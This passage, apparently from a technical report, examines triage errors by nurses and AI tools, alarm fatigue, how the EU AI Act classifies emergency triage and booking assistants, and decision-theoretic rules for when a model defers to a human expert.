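Based on the counts that Sax and colleagues give, nurses both under-triaged and over-triaged Black patients more often than non-Hispanic white patients. They under-triaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by white patients, and over-triaged 34.6% and 26.0% respectively. These rates are not adjusted, so differences between hospitals or in patients' reasons for coming could explain some of the gap. Under-triage rates also varied threefold between hospitals.

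Even when nurses apply the same scale to everyone, the same triage level can carry different risks for different groups. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 emergency stays at one American hospital. Patients aged 80 and over died or went into intensive care 1.96 times as often as expected from the rates among adults under 65 at the same triage levels. A rule that escalates levels I and II and leaves level III to wait would therefore expose older patients to more risk than younger ones.

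One reason may be that older patients can look better than they are. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* reports that staff at a hospital in Kraków under-triaged 34.4% of severely injured patients aged 65 and over. Among those with head and neck injuries, the under-triaged patients had a median Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15, which means fully alert, while the correctly triaged patients had a median of 5. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it treated an asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

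### First labels that later handlers do not question

A wrong label does more harm if the next person relies on it. Relying on it is a form of *anchoring*, in which an early piece of information influences later judgements too much. Staff in HSSIB's skin cancer case anchored in this way when they assumed that the patient was already under follow-up.

Language models also anchor on a patient's first complaint, as *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* reports. ChatGPT Health responded to other people's opinions too. In borderline cases, its advice differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without a remark from a friend or relative, and in 32 of 240 with one. Of those 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. In cases with one correct triage level, the remark had no significant effect on under-triage. This is somewhat reassuring, but a clinic most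 needs an independent judgement on borderline messages.

The best evidence on the cost of a wrong first label comes from three conditions in which delay can kill. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, followed 5,929 patients at the same 21 hospitals, 36.7% of whom the nurses had under-triaged. They compared the timing of care after adjusting for age, vital signs, main complaint and other factors:

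| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear in the aorta | Scan ordered | 37.2 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
| Tear in the aorta | Drug to slow the heart ordered | 30.7 minutes | 48.3 minutes |
| Tear in the aorta | Total time in the department | 295 minutes | 359 minutes |
| Bleed around the brain | Scan ordered | 12.8 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Bleed around the brain | Blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 minutes | 118.3 minutes |
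| Major heart attack | Heart tracing ordered | Under 5 minutes | Under 5 minutes |

The extra 64 minutes for a torn aorta matter because, for some types of tear, the estimated risk of death is 0.5–2% for every hour after symptoms begin. The label may not have caused all of the delay, since a patient who looked well to the triage nurse may also have looked well to the doctor, and the adjustments would not fully account for that. The 2.4-minute difference in ordering brain scans is probably too small to matter.

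Heart attack patients lost no meaningful time, even though nurses put 16.1% of them at level III. All 21 hospitals have a protocol under which the triage nurse gets a rapid heart tracing, and Sax and colleagues think this mattered more than the triage level. The clinic could do something similar by asking every patient who mentions their chest the same few questions, whatever label the classifier has chosen. A nurse would read the answers before seeing the label.

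### False alarms and the reviewer's attention

A clinic that worries about missed cases can escalate more messages, but a nurse has to read them, and people respond less to alerts after many false ones. This is called *alarm fatigue*, and it matters because a high-stakes message leads to help only if the router escalates it and the nurse then recognises it. If *s* is the router's sensitivity and *r* is the share of escalated high-stakes messages that the nurse recognises, the clinic catches *s* × *r* of all high-stakes messages.

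In the earlier example, the router escalates 8 of 10 high-stakes messages and 200 low-stakes ones. If the nurse recognises 95% of the escalated high-stakes messages (*r* = 95%), the clinic catches 7.6 out of 10 on average. Suppose the clinic then lowers the router's threshold, and the router escalates 9 of the 10 along with 1,000 low-stakes messages. The nurse now opens about 112 messages for each high-stakes one, up from 26. If this wears down the nurse's attention and *r* falls to 70%, the clinic catches only 6.3 out of 10, fewer than it did with the less sensitive router.

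These numbers are invented, and the most important one is the fall in *r*. With this change of threshold, the clinic does better as long as *r* falls by less than a ninth. The clinic can't tell from the router's own statistics how far *r* has fallen, so it has to record what the nurse did with each escalation.

At one minute per message, even a nurse who never tires needs about three and a half hours for the original 208 escalations and almost 17 hours for the new 1,009. Urgent messages will wait behind routine ones unless the clinic adds staff or sorts the queue again, and the second sorting can also go wrong.

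False alarms are common in practice. Most of the messages that DWP's benefits tool flagged were not urgent, and the Californian nurses over-triaged almost nine visits for each one they under-triaged. ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor in 83 of 128 responses where staying at home was right. Many of these alarms were reasonable given what was known at the time, and a clinic that tried to eliminate false alarms would miss more real cases.

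### People who learn which words get attention

The two headache descriptions show that a phrase can decide whether a patient gets urgent advice. Once people know which phrases work, some will use them whether or not they apply. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. It includes the doctors' earlier accounts of patients gaming online forms, which don't measure how often this happens.

Suppose a clinic's router receives 20 messages a month that mention chest pain, and 4 of them come from patients in danger. Patients then learn that mentioning chest pain gets them a call the same day, and another 80 start to do it. The share of these messages that are serious falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 25, although just as many patients are in danger as before. If the clinic responds by giving the phrase less weight, patients who use it honestly will wait longer.

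Patients who don't know the phrase can also lose out. Someone who writes that their chest "feels a bit funny" may stay with the booking assistant, while a better-informed patient with a minor problem gets the nurse. This would favour people who are used to dealing with the health service and write fluently in its terms.

Keeping the trigger words secret would reduce the problem, but patients need to know which symptoms to report, such as chest tightness, and public health advice describes warning signs for that reason. A better defence is to follow the trigger phrase with a check that is harder to fake, such as a heart tracing in an emergency department. A booking assistant can only ask when the pain started and what makes it worse, but these questions will deter some people who are exaggerating, and the answers will help the nurse assess everyone else.

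### What written cases and hospital records can measure

Written cases test judgement on a fixed text. Researchers can change one detail and see what happens, as when normal laboratory results made the crisis banner disappear. Hospital records could not isolate that effect as cleanly. But written cases cannot show how often such a patient turns up, what the patient would have said if asked, or whether they would have followed the advice. A panel of doctors also decides which answer is correct, and the asthma case shows that a lot can depend on their decision.

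The study by Bean and colleagues adds real people, and random assignment means the differences between its groups came from the tools they used. However, its participants were acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache can notice it getting worse, and may be more or less frightened and careful than someone playing a role.

Hospital records cover real patients in their real proportions, but they show only the outcomes that someone recorded. Sax and colleagues excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have been under-triaged and tired of waiting. Their definitions can also miss the harm they are meant to detect. A level II patient counted as under-triaged only if they received a life-saving treatment within an hour of arriving. If a patient who should have been at level I was placed at level II and, because of the wait, received that treatment 70 minutes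 after arriving, the study would count them as correctly triaged.

The definitions can also count too many cases as under-triage, because they depend on what happened later. A patient who was stable at triage and collapsed three hours afterwards counts as under-triaged, even if no nurse could have predicted it. The clinic's records contain even less information. If the patient with the tight chest has a heart attack on Wednesday, the hospital will record it, but the clinic's log may show only a completed booking and a missed appointment on Thursday.

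## Risk categories fixed in advance: the EU AI Act

The clinic's router assesses one message at a time, whereas the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts whole AI systems into risk levels before they receive any messages. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are legal but must meet many requirements. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the Act places almost no rules on the rest.

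A system's level depends mostly on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so suppose the clinic is in Dublin. The software company that sold it the booking assistant is the provider, and the clinic is the deployer. The assistant's purpose is to book, move and cancel appointments. The purpose and the risk level stay the same even when a patient mentions a tight chest.

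The Act therefore labels types of use as "high-risk", whereas stakes depend on the individual task. A high-risk system can handle mostly low-stakes tasks, and an emergency can still come to a system outside that category.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out when a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the Commission reads that article and gives examples. The guidelines were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026, so the examples could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of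 Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Under the first route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an independent body. These products include medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that medical device law requires independent assessment for all but the simplest class of devices. An assistant that only moves appointments would not normally be a medical device, but one that tells a patient how urgent their chest tightness is might be.

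The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the product route and has been in force since 27 July. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency, with no safety role, is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is close to a test of stakes, since it depends on what happens when the system fails as well as what the system is for. But it applies only to regulated products, and the booking assistant isn't part of one.

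Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act, even if that use is not its main purpose. The annex names specific uses, such as credit scoring, in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A use that is not on the list doesn't make a system high-risk under this rule, however dangerous it turns out to be, unless the Commission adds it through a formal amendment. The Commission has to review the list every year.

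### Exemptions and self-assessment

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates them as follows:

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level of course | Ranking documents, or marking some as less useful |
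| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Replacing the decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
| Preparatory task | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but it also states that meeting one is enough, without a separate assessment of the remaining risk. A provider that relies on an exemption therefore does not have to estimate how often its system will handle a serious case, or how badly such a case could go.

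None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, including their health. Sorting patients by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve judgement or prediction. A model that reads a patient's message and estimates the chance that they are having a heart attack is very likely profiling them. Estimating stakes for patients may therefore often amount to profiling, which would rule out the exemptions for most routers that do it within a listed use.

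The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write down the intended purpose, the listed use, the condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database and give the written assessment to the authorities if they ask.

The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration duty for exempted systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored it with simplified content, according to a June briefing also titled *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the final regulation, the registration form in Annex VIII of the Act no longer includes the provider's short summary of why it considers the system exempt or the list of countries where the system is available. Providers must still state which condition they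 rely on. A clinic that checks the database, as the Commission encourages buyers to do, can therefore see that a product's maker claims a "narrow procedural task", but not the maker's reasoning.

### Emergency triage and appointment booking

The entry in Annex III that matters most for the clinic is point 5(d). It covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or decides which call they go to first, and emergency patient triage systems. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

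| High-risk | Outside point 5(d) |
|---|---|
| Classifying calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency | Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Identifying patients by their biometric data |
| A chatbot that triggers emergency medical services in a medical institution | Estimating healing time to plan the use of beds |
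| A mental health crisis chatbot that assesses how urgent a contact is | Scheduling medical appointments |

The Commission does not classify appointment scheduling as high-risk because it is not one of the listed purposes and "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". The clinic's booking assistant is therefore outside the high-risk category and doesn't need an exemption.

The Commission's reason correctly describes what scheduling software is for, but the BMA survey and the VA's message threads showed that it is less reliable as a prediction of what patients will write to the software.

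Calling the message about chest tightness an emergency call would not change the answer. The Act does not define "emergency call", so the Commission looks to EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication goes to a designated centre that is the first to receive requests for emergency help. Text messages can count, but even if this one describes an emergency, it went to the clinic's inbox, which is not such a centre, and it asks for an appointment on Thursday.

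The clinic could respond to the near miss in several ways, and the legal result depends on which it chooses:

- It could show every patient a notice to ring 112 or 999 if they have chest pain. This classifies nobody, so the assistant should stay outside the list.
- It could send every message containing the word "chest" to a nurse. A fixed rule written entirely by people is generally not an AI system under the Act, so adding it should not change the category either.
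- It could have a model estimate how urgent each message is and put the nurse's queue in that order. This resembles both the emergency department tool and the crisis chatbot. But both of those serve emergency services, and an ordinary clinic is not one, so the category is uncertain.
- It could let the assistant alert an emergency team by itself. This is close to the chatbot that triggers emergency services, which is high-risk.

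This gives providers a reason to leave out safety checks. An assistant that ignores symptoms is outside the high-risk category, while one that looks for emergencies may be inside it, even though the second is probably better for the patient. There is no evidence yet that providers have removed safety checks for this reason, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply. A careful provider of a triage feature would do much of what the Act requires anyway, but for a small company that sells booking software, leaving the feature out is cheaper.

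General health chatbots are harder to place than either example. ChatGPT Health tells people whether to go to an emergency department, which is a kind of triage, but it does not sort patients for an emergency service. None of the Commission's examples under point 5(d) covers this use. Its classification could depend on how the provider describes the product and whether it counts as a medical device.

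### When a router is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for routers. A router that decides which refund requests a shop's staff see first is not high-risk, because handling refunds is not a listed use. The clinic's intent classifier is also outside the list as long as it only supports scheduling.

Suppose instead that a hospital's emergency department uses a router to sort written messages that patients send before they arrive. A router that separates requests for medical records from questions about parking might qualify for that exemption, because sorting documents into fixed categories can be a narrow procedural task. But a router that estimates stakes scores or ranks the messages. In paragraph 93 of the draft, the European Commission rules out the exemption for most systems that score or rank their input, or label it as more or less useful, because they are likely to have a broader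 effect on the human assessment that follows.

A label can have the same effect without any score. The clinic's classifier filed the message about chest tightness under "move" without ranking it, and no nurse saw it. The Commission gives a filing system for visa applications as an example of an exempt system, on the condition that it does not filter out or hide documents. By the same reasoning, an emergency department probably could not rely on the exemption for a classifier that keeps some messages from the nurse, however simple its categories are.

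Dividing the router into parts doesn't exempt it either. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision in a listed use. The Commission applies this to AI agents that coordinate their actions, and says that exempting one module does not exempt the whole system. For example, a provider could not sell an emergency department separate "urgency" and "queue" modules and call each one procedural. A separable part that does not feed into the decision can still stay outside the combined system. The clinic's assistant and an outside triage chatbot would probably be separate if the assistant only showed patients a link to the chatbot, but probably not if it used the chatbot's answer to choose how soon to see the patient.

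Under paragraph 70, adding a human reviewer does not lower an automated system's risk classification, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. Engineers, by contrast, often treat human review as what makes a system low-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker to those that seem life-threatening. The system is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision. This seems right, because false alarms can greatly reduce a reviewer's attention, and the call-taker depends on the system to point out the calls that cannot wait.

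Human involvement can still matter indirectly, as evidence that a system's task is only preparatory, but the Commission draws a fine distinction here. It exempts a tool that interprets weather data to help place fire crews in advance, partly because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result. It classifies a tool that gives clear recommendations on where to send staff during a wildfire as high-risk, although people decide there too. The difference seems to be how specific the output is. A router that picks what a nurse should read first is closer to the second tool.

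### Stakes that appear only in use

A category fixed in advance does not change because of a fact that arrives in a message, whether the router overlooked the fact, nobody asked about it, or it arose later. It cannot separate the clinic's 10 high-stakes messages from the other 9,990. If the EU made all booking assistants high-risk because of those 10, it would be over-triaging a whole industry, and every provider of appointment software would take on the full set of duties.

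The Act was not meant to route tasks. A company needs to know its legal duties before it builds and sells a product, and no authority could assess each message. It is fairer to judge the Act by whether it has other ways to regulate a system classified as low-risk that keeps receiving emergencies. It has several, but they mostly address providers and deployers who describe or use a system wrongly.

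Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a system marketed as useful for almost anything counts as having high-risk purposes too, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This rule could apply to a company that sold the clinic an assistant to "handle everything your patients send", but probably not to one that consistently described the same software as a booking tool.

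Foreseeability has a limited effect on how a system is classified. The European Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it. A provider can know that some patients will mention chest pain to a booking assistant without making emergency triage one of the assistant's purposes. Writing "not for emergencies" in all its materials would strengthen the provider's position, but it would not stop patients from sending urgent messages.

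Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. According to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a recruiter who has Microsoft's Copilot summarise CVs remains a deployer, but a company that uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates may become the provider of a high-risk system. The clinic could become one too if it reconfigured its booking assistant to triage emergencies. A patient who mentions a symptom does not change the clinic's duties, because the patient does not decide what the system is for.

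The Digital Omnibus also added detail to the original provider's duties to the new one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A clinic that added triage to a product with such a restriction could take on a provider's duties without learning how the underlying model tends to fail.

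Authorities can also correct a wrong category. Article 80 lets them examine a system that its provider exempted under Article 6(3), require compliance with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid those rules. This is a check on self-assessment, but it does little about the booking assistant, which is outside the list and so never needed an exemption. Authorities also review whether the provider applied the legal test correctly, and one missed heart attack would not show that a scheduling tool was really a triage tool.

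### Duties that depend on the category

The Act deals with stakes in use mainly through the duties it places on high-risk systems. Few of them extend further:

| Duty | High-risk system | System exempted under Article 6(3) | Booking assistant outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, including from foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | Yes | No | No |
| Keep automatic logs (Article 12) | Yes | No | No |
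| Enable human oversight (Article 14) | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Yes | No | No |
| Register in the EU database (Article 49) | Yes, for most Annex III uses | Yes, with less detail | No |
| Document the exemption (Article 6(4)) | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Yes, if it interacts with people | Yes, if it interacts with people | Yes |
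| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Foreseeable misuse cannot make a narrowly described system high-risk, but if the system is high-risk for another reason, its provider must assess the risks of that misuse. If the booking assistant were high-risk, its provider would have to consider what happens when a patient reports a symptom to it. Because the assistant isn't high-risk, the Act leaves this to the provider's judgement.

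Incident reporting has a similar gap. The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health. It normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. If the patient with the tight chest has a heart attack on Wednesday, the Act doesn't require anyone to report the booking assistant's part in it. This gap also makes the list in Annex III harder to correct. The Commission reviews the list every year, but the duty to report harm covers only systems already in the high-risk category. Evidence about other systems has to come from complaints, researchers, journalists or the health service's own investigations.

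Other laws still apply to the booking assistant, including data protection law and the rules on medical negligence. The provider and the clinic can also adopt the high-risk duties voluntarily, and even the least demanding of these, logging, would help. If the log kept the patient's whole message rather than only "booking completed", a nurse could later check a sample of the unescalated tasks.

### When the rules take effect

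None of the high-risk duties applies yet, but the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI already does. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026.

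The high-risk duties for an emergency triage tool that is also a medical device may start in December 2027 or eight months later, depending on how one reads the draft guidelines. Osborne Clarke reads them as applying Annex III and the product rules at once, so the Annex III duties would start on the earlier date. But the draft also describes Annex III as the route for triage systems that do not qualify under the product rules, which would give a tool that does qualify the later date.

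The high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that buys an existing triage chatbot in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without those rules applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they do not change.

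## Deferral rules when the costs are known

The EU AI Act sorts systems by their purpose, which doesn't settle how the clinic should handle a particular message. To decide that, the clinic needs to compare the likely cost of letting the assistant act with the cost of asking a nurse. If it knows both, the simplest rule is one line of algebra.

### The threshold rule

Let *c_w* be the cost of a wrong automated action, *c_l* the cost of an escalation, and *p* the probability that the model is right. A correct action costs nothing. If the model acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. If it escalates, the cost is *c_l*. The model should therefore escalate when

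(1 − *p*) × *c_w* > *c_l*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*.

Only the *cost ratio*, *c_w* divided by *c_l*, affects the threshold:

| Cost ratio | Escalate when *p* is below | Expected cost of acting at *p* = 90%, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 50 |

A model should act when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of escalating. A model that is right 90% of the time should therefore act if an error costs as much as 4 escalations, and escalate if it costs as much as 100. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this rule minimizes expected cost, as long as the model's confidence equals its real chance of being right.

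At the clinic, *p* has to be the probability that handling the message only as a booking does no harm, not the classifier's confidence in the label "move".

When the costs are known, the optimal rule is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and decline to answer if that loss exceeds the cost of declining. The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) minimised expected risk using weights "preassigned to measure the consequences of system decisions". In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule for any set of losses. They credit Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model of a *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to answer.

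This general version matters when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the clinic's assistant has three options, with these invented costs, measured in escalations:

| Action | Patient is fine | Patient is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Handle as a booking | 0 | 500 |
| Tell the patient to ring 999 | 20 | 0 |
| Send to the nurse | 1 | 1 |

If the chance of danger is *u*, booking costs 500 × *u* on average and the 999 advice costs 20 × (1 − *u*). The assistant should book when *u* is below 0.2%, give the 999 advice when *u* is above 95%, and ask the nurse in between. A single confidence threshold can't produce these decisions, because the assistant should ask the nurse at *u* = 1%, when its confidence that the patient is fine is 99%, but give the 999 advice at *u* = 96%, when its confidence that the patient is in danger is only 96%.

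### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and abstains otherwise. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a model with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that the model answers. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those tasks, which is its error rate if every error counts as 1. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. The *risk-coverage curve* plots one against the other.

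They also studied the far end of the curve, where the model must never be wrong. Their model answers only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the set of possible rules is finite and one of them is perfect, the model makes no errors and abstains less often as the training data grow. But even in a task as simple as separating two classes with a straight line, a model that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on everything for some distributions of data. A clinic that will accept no missed cases may therefore have to send every message to the nurse.

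Most applications accept some errors and need a threshold that keeps them under a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, find one as follows:

1. Take a trained model and a labelled sample that it has not seen, and sort the sample by the model's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. "Plausibly" here means with a probability above a small figure, such as 0.1%, which the method divides among the thresholds it tries.
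4. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. If not, try a higher one.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. They used about 5,000 images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them. The last column is a calculation from their results, and gives the error rate on only the images that each row adds to the one above:

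| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on answered images | Error rate on the added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

Every error rate in the third column is below its target. But with a target of 5%, the network still answers some images on which it is wrong 40% of the time, because thousands of easy images keep the average low. Under the threshold rule, accepting a 40% chance of error makes sense only if an error costs less than 2.5 times as much as an escalation. At a cost ratio of 4, coverage should be roughly 90%, and at a ratio of 100 it should be below 78.6%.

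Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a target error rate because meaningful costs are often hard to state, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The target still implies a cost ratio, even though the designer doesn't have to state one. Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the best strategy is to decline when the expected loss on an input is above some cut-off, whether the designer fixes the cost of declining, the highest acceptable risk or the lowest acceptable coverage. The three versions differ only in how they set the cut-off.

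An error target can also be too easy to meet when serious cases are rare. At the clinic's base rate of 1 in 1,000, a router that never escalates would meet a 1% target with full coverage. A useful target would have to be well below 0.1%. To be 99.9% sure that the error rate is below 0.05% for one threshold fixed in advance, the clinic would need about 13,800 labelled messages above that threshold, with no missed cases.

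### Taking the expert's errors into account

Selective prediction does not account for what happens after the model abstains. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that someone still has to decide, and that this person makes mistakes too. They propose *learning to defer*, which trains the model to choose between its own answer and the expert's so that the two together do as well as possible. They show that selective prediction is the special case in which the expert does equally well on every task.

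The threshold for escalating is lower when the expert can also be wrong. If the expert is right with probability *q*, an escalation costs *c_l* plus (1 − *q*) × *c_w* for the expert's errors, so the model should escalate only when *p* is below *q* − *c_l*/*c_w*. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives this formula for a small language model that can hand over to a larger one. If *c_w* is 100 times *c_l* and the expert is a nurse who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 99% to 94%. A model that is right 96% of the time should then keep the task, although the basic rule would escalate it.

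The expert's accuracy can also vary from one kind of task to another. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at recognising a non-pigmented form of it. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Suppose a hospital has 200 skin lesions to assess and the doctor has time for 100 of them. These numbers are invented:

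| Lesions | Model is right on | Doctor is right on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pigmented | 90 | 97 |
| 100 non-pigmented | 70 | 60 |

Selective prediction sends the doctor the non-pigmented lesions, where the model is least confident, and gets 90 + 60 = 150 right. Learning to defer sends the pigmented lesions, where the doctor improves most on the model, and gets 97 + 70 = 167 right. A doctor with time for all 200 would get 157 right, and the model alone would get 160, so deferring the cases where the model is least confident does worse here than not deferring at all.

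The example is simplified in ways that favour learning to defer. An unsure doctor could order a biopsy, and if that raised their accuracy on non-pigmented lesions to 80%, it would be better to defer those lesions instead. A hospital might also want a doctor to be accountable for every possible cancer, even if the doctor makes slightly more errors. Accuracy doesn't measure accountability, so the hospital would have to add accountability as a separate cost or a fixed rule.

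### The deferral loss and its substitutes

To train such a system, researchers need a number that measures how badly it handled each example. In the usual version, *x* is the task and *y* is the correct answer, and the *deferral loss* is:

- 0 if the model answers correctly
- 1 if the model answers wrongly
- *c*(*x*, *y*) if the model defers

The cost function *c*(*x*, *y*) can be 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when the expert is right, with an optional added charge for the expert's time. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, argue that a constant cost leaves out the quality of the expert, which the system relies on when it defers.

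When *c*(*x*, *y*) counts only the expert's errors, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that task, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They also show that estimating the two probabilities separately and comparing them can make poor use of a model of limited ability. Suppose an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases may end up poor at both groups. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can fit the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the expert.

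The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps, whereas a neural network is trained through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose a model scores an urgent message as 60% "routine", 10% "urgent" and 30% "defer". It answers "routine", so the loss is 1. If an adjustment changes the scores to 50%, 20% and 30%, the model has improved, but it still answers "routine", so the loss stays at 1 and doesn't show that the adjustment was in the right direction.

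Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is easier to minimise. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds a penalty of −log of the score for the correct answer to a second penalty of −log of the score for "defer", which applies only when the expert was right. For the urgent message, if the nurse was right, the surrogate is −log(0.1) − log(0.3) = 3.5 before the adjustment and −log(0.2) − log(0.3) = 2.8 after it. If the nurse was wrong, the second penalty disappears and the model gets no reward for deferring.

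A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the deferral loss. Researchers have proved three kinds of guarantee:

- *Bayes-consistency* means that a model which gets the surrogate as low as any function could also gets the deferral loss as low as possible. Real models can't represent every function, so this is a minimum requirement.
- *Realizable H-consistency* concerns the set of models actually in use, which mathematicians call *H*. If some model in the set has a deferral loss of zero, then minimising the surrogate within the set finds a model with zero loss.
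- An *H-consistency bound* limits how far a model can be from the best deferral loss, given how far it is from the best surrogate loss. It applies to partly trained models as well.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate was the first to be Bayes-consistent for this problem, but Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is not realizable H-consistent. They proposed another surrogate that is, and left open whether it was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, proves that it is, and gives a surrogate with all three guarantees for any cost function with values between 0 and 1. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to several experts, including the case where the model already exists and only the deferral rule needs training. An example would be a clinic that buys its assistant and chooses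 between deferring to a nurse, a pharmacist or a doctor.

The bounds can be loose. For the logistic version of the 2023 surrogate with one expert, if the set of models is rich enough, the excess deferral loss is at most about 2.8 times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.01 of the best, training would have to bring the surrogate loss within about 0.00001 of its own best. Models often do much better than this worst case. More importantly for the clinic, these guarantees cover only how well training minimises a given loss, not whether that loss measures harm.

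### Five premises

The three methods depend on five premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Threshold rule | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Needed | Only the ranking matters | The comparison with the expert must be right |
| Known costs | Needed | Replaced by a target | Needed |
| An available expert with measured performance | Assumes an expert who is always right | Not considered | Needed |
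| New tasks that resemble the old ones | Needed for calibration | Needed | Needed |
| One decision per task | Needed | Needed | Needed |

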